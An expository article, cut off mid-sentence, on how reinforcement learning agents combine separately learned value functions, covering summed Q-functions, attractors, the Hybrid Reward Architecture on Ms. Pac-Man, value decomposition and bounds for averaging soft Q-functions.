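# Combining Separately Learned Value Functions: Summed Q-Functions, Successor Features and Generalized Policy Improvement

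## Values, policies and the question of combining them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by taking actions, each of which changes its surroundings and is scored with a number, the reward. Much of what the agent learns can take the form of a value function, an estimate of future reward. The standard theory deals with one reward and one value function. In a smaller body of work, researchers start with several value functions, each learned for its own goal, and try to derive a single course of action from them. They have added the functions together, taken the largest value among them, recalculated old ones under new priorities, and combined them with the logical operations "and", "or" and "not".

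Engineers mostly combine separately learned value functions so that an agent can reuse old learning on a new task. Some people who study the internals of trained agents are interested for a different reason. They think an agent might have several learned values, each active in its own kind of situation, all steering one planner, and the mathematics of combined value functions is an obvious place to look for a formal model of such an agent. It is less clear whether that mathematics provides a usable model, and the answer depends a good deal on what exactly "combine" means.

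### Reward, policy and value

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

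The discount makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps from now. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some moment on, and the agent aims to maximize the expected return. It acts according to a policy, $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

The action value, or Q-function, scores an action by the return that follows it:

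$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right].$$

The last condition in that formula is easy to skip over. An action value is a forecast, and the forecast assumes something about how the agent will behave afterwards. $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that it will follow $\pi$, good or bad. The optimal action value, $Q^*$, assumes that it will do the best thing possible from the next step onward. The two satisfy almost the same recursive equation:

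$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right],\ a' \sim \pi \qquad\qquad Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

On the left, the next action comes from $\pi$, and on the right, it is the highest-scoring action. The same action in the same state, under the same reward, can therefore have two quite different values, both correct. This becomes a serious problem when several value functions share one agent, because the agent's later behavior may match none of the policies on which those values are based.

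Acting greedily means taking the action with the highest value in the current state, $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. If the values are $Q^*$, acting greedily is optimal. If they are $Q^{\pi}$ for some policy $\pi$, it gives a policy at least as good as $\pi$, though it may be far from optimal.

### A hall with two exits

A small example illustrates these definitions. An agent stands in a hall and has two goals, L and R, each with its own reward. The left exit gives a reward of 1 for L, and the right exit gives a reward of 1 for R. The agent can also wait or step down to a landing. From the landing it can go back up to the hall, wait, or leave by a lower exit that gives a reward of 0.75 for each goal. Every exit ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9.

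| Place | Action | Reward for L | Reward for R | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Left exit | 1 | 0 | End |
| Hall | Right exit | 0 | 1 | End |
| Hall | Wait | 0 | 0 | Hall |
| Hall | Step down | 0 | 0 | Landing |
| Landing | Return | 0 | 0 | Hall |
| Landing | Wait | 0 | 0 | Landing |
| Landing | Lower exit | 0.75 | 0.75 | End |

A component value is an action-value function for one goal, to be combined with others. The total reward is the weighted sum of the component rewards, and it is the measure of the combined policy unless a particular method uses another. In the hall, both weights are 1, so the total reward is 1 at the left exit, 1 at the right exit and 1.5 at the lower exit.

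From the landing, the best action is to leave by the lower exit, which gives a total reward of 1.5 at once, because every other action only delays an exit. From the hall, stepping down and then leaving by the lower exit is worth $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. Either upper exit is worth 1, and waiting one step before stepping down is worth $0.9 \times 1.35 = 1.215$. The optimal value of the hall is therefore 1.35, and any way of combining L and R that achieves less is suboptimal.

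An agent with only L's reward would never go down the stairs, because the left exit gives it 1 immediately, while the lower exit would give it $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. The same holds for R and the right exit. Going down the stairs is a compromise action, which is not optimal for either component but is good for both.

The hall also shows the gap between $Q^{\pi}$ and $Q^*$. Let $\pi$ be the policy that always takes the left exit from the hall and returns to the hall from the landing. For the total reward, the optimal value of stepping down from the hall is 1.35, but its value under $\pi$ is only 0.81, because $\pi$ climbs straight back up and leaves on the left two steps late. Acting greedily on the values of $\pi$ therefore still sends the agent left from the hall. On the landing, however, the lower exit is worth 1.5 and climbing back is worth 0.9, so the agent switches to the lower exit.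 Recomputing the values for this new policy raises the value of stepping down to 1.35, and a second round of greedy choice then sends the agent down the stairs. The first round didn't change the choice in the hall because its values still assumed that the agent would climb back from the landing.

### Soft values and temperature

A greedy agent always picks the action with the highest score, so if one action scores 1.35 and another 1.34, it never picks the second. Several of the methods for combining values use a softer rule, in which the agent picks better actions more often and the objective also rewards randomness itself.

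The measure of randomness is entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$, which is zero for a policy that always picks one action and largest for one that picks all of them equally often. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, train agents to maximize reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy at every state they visit. The number $\alpha$ is the temperature, and it sets how much entropy counts against reward. A soft Q-function is the action value that goes with this objective. It scores an action by its immediate reward plus all the discounted reward and entropy to come. For a finite set of actions, the equations are

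$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(s')\right], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right),$$

and the optimal policy is

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\alpha}\right) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The soft value $V_{\text{soft}}$ is both the value of being in the state and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) calls the resulting policy "a soft version of the greedy policy", which is fair because the action with the highest soft value is always the most likely one. Other papers describe the same policy in terms from physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), the policy is an energy-based model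 over actions, with the negative soft Q-function as its energy.

As the temperature goes to zero, the logarithm of the sum becomes an ordinary maximum, which recovers the standard theory. At higher temperatures, the policy spreads probability more evenly across actions. *Soft Q Network* (2019) points out that two equally attractive actions get equal probability, whereas a greedy agent would pick one arbitrarily.

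Temperature strongly affects the agent's behavior in the hall. Solving the soft equations for the total reward at a temperature of 0.1 gives an agent that steps down with probability of about 0.72, waits with probability 0.24, and takes each upper exit less than 2% of the time, which is recognizably the optimal policy with some noise. At a temperature of 1, the agent rarely leaves. It takes either upper exit only about 0.5% of the time and otherwise drifts between the hall and the landing, because it gains entropy with each step inside the building and none after it exits. The soft value of the hall is then nearly 7, though no policy can collect more than 1.35 in reward.

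This comes from counting *future* randomness. An agent that applied the same exponential formula, at temperature 1, to the ordinary optimal values (1, 1, 1.215 and 1.35) would leave by an upper exit on its first step 43% of the time. Haarnoja and colleagues stress that the older practice, Boltzmann exploration, randomizes only the present choice, while their objective also steers the agent towards states where it will have many options later. Soft and ordinary Q-functions are therefore different quantities, and a theorem about combining one kind does not automatically hold for the other.

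Their reason for wanting such policies also matters for combining them. An agent trained this way tries to learn all the ways of performing a task, whereas a conventional agent learns one. Their example is a robot that first learns every way of moving forward and later specializes in running or bounding. An agent that knows only its preferred action for each goal provides little information about its second choices, which a compromise between goals has to draw on.

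### Several values, one planner

Part of the interest in combined values comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022 to explain how human values form. A shard is a learned computation that becomes active in certain contexts and influences an agent's decisions. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this makes the person more inclined towards friendship in certain contexts. On the Alignment Forum's reference page, Udell and Noosphere89 extend the definition of a shard to artificial neural networks trained by reinforcement.

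Shard theory is stated in words and does not specify how to combine shards numerically. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* says that there is "no way of attaching numbers to its concepts", and that this makes explanations in terms of shards hard to disprove. For example, if an agent eats a doughnut, one can say that its doughnut shard was strong, and if it abstains, one can say that some other shard was stronger.

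The post then gives a hypothetical numerical example. One shard favors doughnuts and another favors being thin, and each shard's bidding power depends on the surroundings. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut shard 10 bids and the thinness shard 1. A doughnut in the next room gives them 5 and 1, and a mirror gives them 1 and 10. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, adding the bids gives 15 against 2, and multiplying them gives 50 against 1. If influence is proportional to bids, the doughnut shard has 88% of it under the first rule and 98% under the second. The post leaves the choice between the rules to experiment.

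The discussion beneath the post considers an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, with one proposed shard for approaching the cheese and another for heading to the upper right corner. The proposal fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's moves. It also fails if the only function that works is a list of every situation and the agent's move in it, since such a list explains nothing.

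Value functions look attractive against this background. Each component assigns a number to every action in every state, a combination rule turns those numbers into one policy, and the result is a definite prediction. There are also theorems about how well the combined policy does. But the theorems concern the return on a stated reward, and an agent could earn that return without containing anything like the components in the formula. It is also disputed whether shards resemble value functions in the first place. So it makes sense to look at the methods on their own terms first, and to put the same five questions to each:

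1. **How did the agent learn the components?** A component value is separately optimized if its forecasts assume that its own goal alone will choose all later actions. Components are jointly trained if the agent learned them while the combined policy was choosing. It also matters whether a stored quantity belongs to a fixed policy or to a reward, a distinction that Di Ventura and colleagues build into their classification of methods.

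2. **What is the combination rule?** A sum and a maximum can pick different actions from identical numbers, and so can a sum of ordinary values and a sum of soft ones.

3. **What does the theory guarantee, and on what assumptions?** A result may promise the optimal policy, a policy no worse than the old ones, or only a limit on the loss. It may require exact values, or rewards of a special form.

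4. **Does a component's influence vary with the situation?** Any Q-function gives different numbers in different states, so some variation comes for free. The doughnut example asks for more than that: the weight of the whole component rises and falls with what is in the room.

5. **What happens when the components favor different actions?** In the hall, L favors the left exit and R the right one. A method might pick a side, alternate, find the stairs, or leave the agent standing where it is.

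## Adding action values: components trained apart or together

The simplest way to combine several action-value functions is to add them and take the action with the largest total. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) applies this rule to an agent made up of several subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. At every step, each subagent supplies a Q-value for every available action, and a central arbiter takes the action with the largest sum.

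Russell and Zimdars see an advantage in giving the arbiter full lists of scores, because in some rival designs each subagent only recommends an action. In the hall with two exits, L would recommend the left exit and R the right exit. Neither would recommend the stairs, which are the best choice for the two together, so an arbiter choosing among recommendations could not choose the stairs. An arbiter with the full scores might.

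Whether it takes that chance depends on what the scores assume about the agent's later actions. Russell and Zimdars compare two standard learning algorithms that differ on exactly this point. In local Sarsa (the name stands for state, action, reward, state, action), each component $i$ updates its estimate with the action $a'$ that the arbiter actually takes next:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right],$$

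where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In local Q-learning, $\max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$ replaces $Q_i(s',a')$, so each component counts on the next action being the best one for its own goal. Sarsa therefore gives jointly trained components, and Q-learning gives separately optimized ones. Russell and Zimdars report that the arbiter reaches the globally optimal policy with Sarsa and settles for something worse with Q-learning.

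### Why one sum is exact and the other too high

The result for Sarsa follows from the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Suppose the total reward is $\sum_i w_i r_i$ with fixed weights, and every component forecasts its own reward under the same policy $\pi$. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i r_{i,t}\right] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a).$$

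This sum is exact. The components must share a policy and a discount, but their rewards can be any functions of state and action. If $\pi$ is the arbiter's own policy, the sum is that policy's true action value, and acting greedily on it improves the policy as usual. Repeated improvement leads to the optimal policy under the usual conditions for Sarsa, which are that the agent keeps trying every action and its random exploration gradually falls to zero.

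With local Q-learning, each component converges on $Q_i^*$, the value of acting for goal $i$ alone from the next step onward. No policy can do better for goal $i$ than that, so $Q_i^* \geq Q_i^{\pi}$ for every policy $\pi$, including the best policy for the total reward. Adding up the components with positive weights gives

$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i^*(s,a) \;\geq\; Q^*(s,a).$$

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trace the excess to reversing the order of a sum and a maximum. The correct equation adds the components' values for each next action, then takes the maximum. Separate optimization takes each component's maximum before adding, so the maxima can come from different next actions even though the agent can take only one.

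In the hall, the overestimate differs greatly between actions. If it were the same for every action, it would do no harm, because the ranking of the actions would not change.

| Action in the hall | L, separately optimized | R, separately optimized | Sum | L, jointly trained | R, jointly trained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right exit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
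| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6075 | 0.6075 | 1.215 |
| Step down | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 1.35 |

L's separately optimized value for waiting is 0.9, because after one wasted step the agent could still leave on the left and collect 1. R's value is also 0.9, because the agent could still leave on the right. Each value is correct for an agent with only that goal, but their sum, 1.8, is the value of leaving by both exits on the next step, which is impossible. So the agent waits, and since its position and scores don't change, it waits forever and earns 0, although it would have earned 1 by pursuing either goal alone.

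Stepping down has the same defect to a lesser degree. Each component's value of 0.81 is correct only if the agent climbs back up and leaves by the exit that component values most. An agent that starts on the landing doesn't take the lower exit either, because returning to the hall scores 1.8 and the lower exit scores 1.5. It climbs the stairs and then waits in the hall. The exits are the only actions in the hall with correct sums, because nothing comes after them. Every action that postpones the choice between L and R gets credit for both outcomes.

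Joint training removes the error. If the components forecast the consequences of that same bad policy honestly, waiting and stepping down both score 0 and each exit scores 1, so the arbiter switches to an exit, and on the landing to the lower exit. From there the agent finds the stairs just as it would with a single value function for the total reward: stepping down becomes worth $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$ to each component, or 1.35 in total. One more round of evaluation gives the jointly trained columns of the table, with sums that equal the optimal values exactly. (Sarsa mixes evaluation and improvement instead of alternating them in clean rounds, but it is heading for the same place.)

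After joint training, L's component still ranks the left exit first, at 1 against 0.675 for the stairs, and R's still ranks the right exit first. Training them together corrected their forecasts of what follows a wait or a step down, so summing their values is now enough to select the compromise action.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues give the waiting problem a general form. They call the components advisors and the arbiter an aggregator, and they define an attractor as a state $x$ in which

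$$\max_{a} \sum_j w_j Q_j^*(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_{a} Q_j^*(x,a).$$

The right-hand side is the score a waiting action would have, even if the state doesn't offer one. They prove that an agent with separately optimized components stays in such a state whenever it can.

Removing the option to wait doesn't necessarily help. Without it, the best sum in the hall is 1.62, for stepping down, and the best sum on the landing is 1.8, for going back up, so the agent walks up and down the stairs forever. Laroche and colleagues also describe this possibility, in which the agent keeps moving within a set of states and never completes a goal. They compare the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot decide between food and drink, but they point out that a coin toss would save the donkey because its options are tied. When the agent can wait, waiting has a strictly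 higher sum than any other action, so breaking ties at random would not help.

Attractors can also occur without an exit that ends the episode. In another of their examples, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent away from the other two. With a discount of 0.9, walking into the wall scores $3\gamma^2 = 2.43$ and walking towards any fruit scores $\gamma + 2\gamma^3 \approx 2.36$, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

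Lowering the discount factor can remove an attractor. With two goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, each one step away, waiting scores $\gamma(r_1 + r_2)$, so the agent prefers to wait only if $\gamma > \max(r_1, r_2)/(r_1+r_2)$. This threshold is 0.5 for equal goals and about 0.91 if one goal is worth ten times the other, so attractors are mainly a problem among goals of similar size. Laroche and colleagues also prove that a state cannot be an attractor if $\gamma \leq 1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, provided that outcomes are certain, every move can be undone and no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, this guarantee requires a discount of at most one third, which makes the agent very short-sighted.

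Lowering the discount can get the agent out of the building, but not by the best door. In the hall, the agent takes a side exit when the discount is below 0.5. The stairs are better than a side exit only when $1.5\gamma > 1$, that is, when the discount is above two thirds, and at those discounts the separately optimized sum has the agent wait. Waiting scores higher than the stairs at every discount because the best value each component could get on its own is always higher in the hall than on the landing.

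Laroche and colleagues call a component progressive if no action is ever worse for it than losing one turn. They prove that when all components are progressive, there are no attractors at any discount. Their example is resource scheduling, where working on one job only delays the others. Navigation doesn't qualify, since walking towards one goal usually means walking away from another. The hall doesn't qualify either, because taking the right exit permanently ends L's chances.

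### Three assumptions about later actions

Laroche and colleagues distinguish three ways to train a component, which differ in what they assume about the agent's future actions. Egocentric planning, which is the same as separate optimization, assumes the actions that are best for the component's own goal. Empathic planning, which is the same as joint training, assumes the actions that the aggregator will choose. Laroche and colleagues credit it partly to Russell and Zimdars and to work by Sprague and Ballard from the same year. Agnostic planning, which is neither separate optimization nor joint training, assumes random actions, all equally likely.

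Agnostic planning works better than one would expect. All components evaluate the random policy, so their sum is exact and there are no attractors. But the agent doesn't intend to follow that policy, and acting greedily on its value guarantees only an improvement on random behavior. In the hall, this happens to be enough. Stepping down scores about 1.02 under random continuation and each side exit scores 1, so the agent narrowly prefers the stairs. Lowering the reward at the bottom exit from 0.75 to 0.7 for each goal reduces the score for stepping down to about 0.97. The agent then leaves by a side exit and earns 1, although the stairs would still have been worth 1.26.

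Dangerous places are a bigger problem. A random walker on a bridge tends to fall off, so an agent with agnostic components avoids bridges, even though it would never step off one.

Laroche and colleagues tested all three schemes on the game Pac-Boy. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, 75 of which each have an even chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives a reward of −10, and the game lasts at most 300 steps. The full game has about $10^{28}$ states, but each fruit advisor receives only the player's position and whether its own fruit is still there.

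With a discount of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close, which shows that attractors occur in practice. It barely outscored a simple linear baseline. With the discount cut to 0.4, it played near-optimally. The agnostic agent, at 0.9, rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent, also at 0.9, was near-optimal, though it finished about 20 turns later than the egocentric agent at 0.4 and had some trouble with the last fruits. Its advantage appeared when random noise was added to the rewards. A low discount makes the value of distant rewards so small that noise obscures it, and the empathic agent did better than the egocentric one even with noise of a hundred times the variance.

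The proof that the empathic method finds the optimal policy assumes that every component has access to the full state, because the aggregator's next action depends on all the components. In Pac-Boy, a fruit advisor with no information about the other fruits could only estimate what the aggregator would do. Laroche and colleagues note that convergence is then not guaranteed, though they never saw it fail. Since small inputs are much of the reason for splitting up the task, requiring the full state means that joint training is exact only where it gives up a good part of that benefit.

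This helps explain why people put up with separate optimization. Its summed values are biased, but they may well lead to better decisions when the unbiased values are too hard to learn. In a further test, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples from a 5-by-5 fruit grid, with different quantities as its target. The true optimal values would have given better play if the network had learned them perfectly, but it played better after learning the separately optimized sum, which is a simpler function. Splitting the target into one output per fruit location sped up the training further. Models of animal motivation, in which rewards come from keeping internal quantities such as energy or salt in balance, provide similar evidence. A review of that field, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes a study in which independent subagents each learned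 one bodily need and competed over the choice of action. This modular design was more efficient in complex environments.

### Ms. Pac-Man

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced HRA, the best-known success of summed values. HRA splits a game's reward into parts, gives each part its own output, or head, and picks the action with the largest sum over heads. In the basic version, each head runs Q-learning on its own part of the reward. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum differs from the optimal value function and that acting greedily on it is generally not optimal, but they wanted a function that was easy to learn and good enough.

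They tested it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding ghosts. In one kind of test, the agent always started from the same position, and in the other it started from random points in a human player's game.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier result by a learning agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
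| A3C with similar input processing | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA reached these scores after about 150 million frames, while A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning method at the time, had 800 million. The margin was large, but HRA relied on a lot of human knowledge. The researchers converted the screen into separate maps of where each kind of object was. They designed HRA to start a new value function for each location it discovered in the game's mazes. It learned nearly 1,800 of these, which cut the problem from around $10^{77}$ states to around a thousand per function. They also set by hand how much each object counted: 10 for a pellet, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one.

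The object maps alone don't explain the result, because A3C did no better with them than with raw pixels. But A3C had neither the separate location functions nor the hand-set multipliers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding values.

It also doesn't really test separately optimized components, because the location functions in Ms. Pac-Man estimate how soon a random walker would arrive. This is agnostic planning, and the sum of these functions has no attractors. On a smaller fruit-collecting task, Van Seijen and colleagues had found that HRA did best with random-policy values, while a conventional deep Q-network did best with the usual optimal ones.

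The plain sum had another problem. When only a few pellets were left in the maze, the ghost terms outweighed the pellet terms, and the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing the level. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the summed pellet and fruit scores to between 0 and 1 and changing the ghost multiplier to −10. The fix had to come from outside the sum because adding components does not put them on a common scale.

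HRA also reached a higher score of 999,990 points, the maximum the game can display. To get it, the researchers added a head that recorded any sequence of actions that had completed a level without losing a life, and then forced the agent to repeat it. This worked every time because the game is deterministic, so the score is not evidence about combining values.

### Components as a diagnostic tool

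A more modest use of jointly trained components is to help engineers understand why an agent behaves as it does. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) modifies soft actor-critic, a widely used method that trains a policy against a soft Q-function. The modified method learns one Q-function for each term of the reward, all under the current policy, and treats the entropy bonus as one more term. It then improves the policy as usual, using the weighted sum of these Q-functions.

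The identity is exact, but learning many forecasts is harder than learning one. Across eight simulated control tasks, a straightforward implementation did clearly worse than the original method. MacGlashan and colleagues needed two changes to fix this. The original method keeps two estimates of the Q-function and uses the lower one. In the decomposed version, they had to choose the lower estimate by comparing totals rather than individual components. They also used a training technique that balances conflicting updates from different components. With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the original overall.

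Their measure of influence bears directly on whether components can act like context-bound values. It compares the direction in which the total Q-function would push the agent's action with the direction it would push if one component were missing. For a weighted sum this comes down to

$$I_i(s) = \lambda\, \left\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \right\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size. So influence depends on how steeply a component's value changes from one action to the next. A component that adds 1,000 to every action has no influence at all.

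In one run, a simulated two-legged robot crossed rough ground with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. The forward component dominated its decisions almost throughout. The falling component took over twice, at the edge of a pit and when the robot had become stuck. The weights were constant, so a fixed sum can produce what looks very much like a value that switches on in certain situations, because falling is usually not at stake. But a fixed sum can't reproduce the doughnut example in shard theory, where the same stakes count for more when the doughnut is in the room.

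The same information can help in training. Early on, many of these robots learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, and the robots made more early progress. More recent work keeps the shared policy and tracks the components in more detail. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, learns one Q-function per reward term and gives each only the parts of the action that affect its term. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component's forecast by when the reward will arrive.

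### What happens when the weights change

MacGlashan and colleagues list as a limitation of joint training that the component forecasts hold only for the one policy the agent learned. An engineer can multiply the forecasts by new weights to get the exact value of that policy under the new total reward, but not the value of what the agent would do after adapting to the new weights.

Suppose the agent in the hall trained with weight 1 on L and 0 on R. It leaves by the left exit, even if it must first climb back up from the landing. R's component also learns during this training, but its value for the stairs is 0 because an agent that steps down will come back and leave on the left. If R's weight is then raised to 1, the summed values are 1 for each exit, 0.9 for waiting and 0.81 for the stairs, so the agent takes a side exit and misses the value of 1.35 it could get by taking the stairs. If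 training continues with the new weights, R's value for the stairs rises from 0 to 0.675 and L's falls from 0.81 to 0.675, even though neither goal's reward has changed.

This makes it harder to interpret component values as an agent's separate, lasting values. A jointly trained L depends partly on how much weight R had during training. A separately optimized L doesn't depend on R's weight and can go into any mixture unchanged, but it predicts returns for an agent that pursues only L's reward, not for the agent that acts on the mixture. For soft Q-functions, at least, the resulting loss in performance has a known upper bound.

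Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, changed the weights on an agent's component values after training. The agent played Coup, a card game in which players can lie about the cards they hold. It learned four values, for winning, lying successfully, catching lies and baiting opponents into false accusations. Only winning had a nonzero weight in training, so the other three values were estimated for an agent that was playing to win. The researchers then varied the weight on lying between −5 and 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting, with no further training.

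Negative weights nearly eliminated lying and hardly affected the share of games won. Positive weights did more damage, with the win rate falling steadily as the weight rose. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies. Keane and colleagues suggest that few situations in Coup reward a lie, so an agent pushed to lie more must do it when it is risky, while an agent pushed to lie less only gives up a few good opportunities. That seems plausible, but they did not retrain an agent at each new weight, so part of the loss may come from outdated forecasts. They leave open which training weights would make later changes least harmful, and guess that zero is best for a component whose weight might later go negative.

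Adding components can also give wrong values when the weights change during an episode. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), the Q-function is a sum of learned component functions whose weights depend on the current state and goal, and the same weights also blend the agent's basic actions. This is closer in form to the doughnut example than any fixed sum is. But the proof that sums are exact moves the weights outside the expectation, which is valid only if they stay the same at every later step. If R counts for more on the landing than in the hall, adding L and R with the hall's weights gives the stairs the wrong value, even if both components were trained together.

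## Averaging soft Q-functions: the bound and the robot experiments

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much the average of separately optimized soft Q-functions can overestimate value and how much return the agent can lose as a result. It also tests the method on robots.

Their motive was practical. An engineer may want a robot to exercise any subset of its skills at the same time, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of skills. Training a real robot separately for each one would take far too long. Haarnoja and colleagues instead train one soft Q-function per skill and average the ones they need. For two skills,

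$$Q_\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q_1^* + Q_2^*\right), \qquad r_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_1 + r_2\right),$$

where $Q_1^*$ and $Q_2^*$ are the optimal soft Q-functions for the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $r_C$ is the total reward, here a mean. The agent then acts on $Q_\Sigma$ in the usual soft way. At temperature 1, this gives each action a probability proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies of the two components.

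A rule of this kind can favor a compromise action that neither component ranks first. Suppose one component gives three actions the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. The composed policy takes the middle action 72% of the time and each of the others 14% of the time. Soft training helps here because it preserves information about second choices.

### How far off the average can be

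The average is not the optimal soft Q-function of the averaged reward, which I will call $Q_C^*$ in the formulas below. The first result of Haarnoja and colleagues is that it lies above $Q_C^*$ by a limited amount:

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \;\geq\; Q_C^*(s,a) \;\geq\; Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C^*(s,a).$$

The size of $C^*$ depends on how much the two policies disagree. Their overlap in state $s$ is $\rho(s) = \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}$, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. The policy divergence is the Rényi divergence of order one half, $d(s) = -2\log\rho(s)$. It is 0 for identical policies and grows without limit as the overlap approaches 0. For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, an integral replaces the sum.

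The derivation uses the soft backup, which recomputes a Q-function from the reward and the soft value of the next state. Repeated backups from any bounded starting point converge to the optimal soft Q-function. Haarnoja and colleagues start from $Q_\Sigma$ and track how far the backups lower it.

At temperature 1, each component satisfies $Q_i^*(s,a) = V_i^*(s) + \log \pi_i(a|s)$, where $V_i^*$ is its soft value. Substituting this into the soft value of the average gives

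$$\log\sum_a e^{Q_\Sigma(s,a)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_1^*(s)+V_2^*(s)\right) + \log\rho(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_1^*(s)+V_2^*(s)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}d(s).$$

So the soft value of the average is lower than the average of the soft values, by half the divergence. Since $Q_i^*$ is $r_i$ plus the discounted $V_i^*$ of the next state, one backup of the average gives

$$r_C(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q_\Sigma(s',a')}\right] = Q_\Sigma(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}d(s')\right].$$

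The divergence is never negative, so the first backup cannot raise the estimate. Backups also preserve order, meaning that a lower starting function never gives a higher result, so later backups cannot raise the estimate either. The limit, $Q_C^*$, is therefore at most $Q_\Sigma$, which proves the first inequality.

For the second, suppose that after some number of backups the estimate has fallen by at most $C(s,a)$. The next backup subtracts half the divergence in the next state, plus whatever the estimate had already lost there. Different actions may have lost different amounts, and the proof takes the largest:

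$$C(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}d(s') + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\right].$$

This recursion converges to $C^*$, which is an ordinary optimal value function with disagreement in place of reward. Haarnoja and colleagues describe it as the value of an adversarial policy that seeks out the states where the components disagree most.

The main text of their paper gives the recursion with the whole divergence, but the proof in the appendix correctly arrives at half of it. In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) obtain a coefficient of $1-b$ for a mixture with weights $b$ and $1-b$, which is one half for equal weights. The published bound is still true, because a larger $C^*$ only makes it looser, but it is twice as loose as necessary.

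### From wrong values to lost return

Knowing that the values are too high by at most $C^*$ doesn't settle how well the agent will do. A second result, Theorem 1 in the paper, concerns the composed policy itself. If $\pi_\Sigma$ is that policy and $Q_C^{\pi_\Sigma}$ is its soft value on the averaged reward, then

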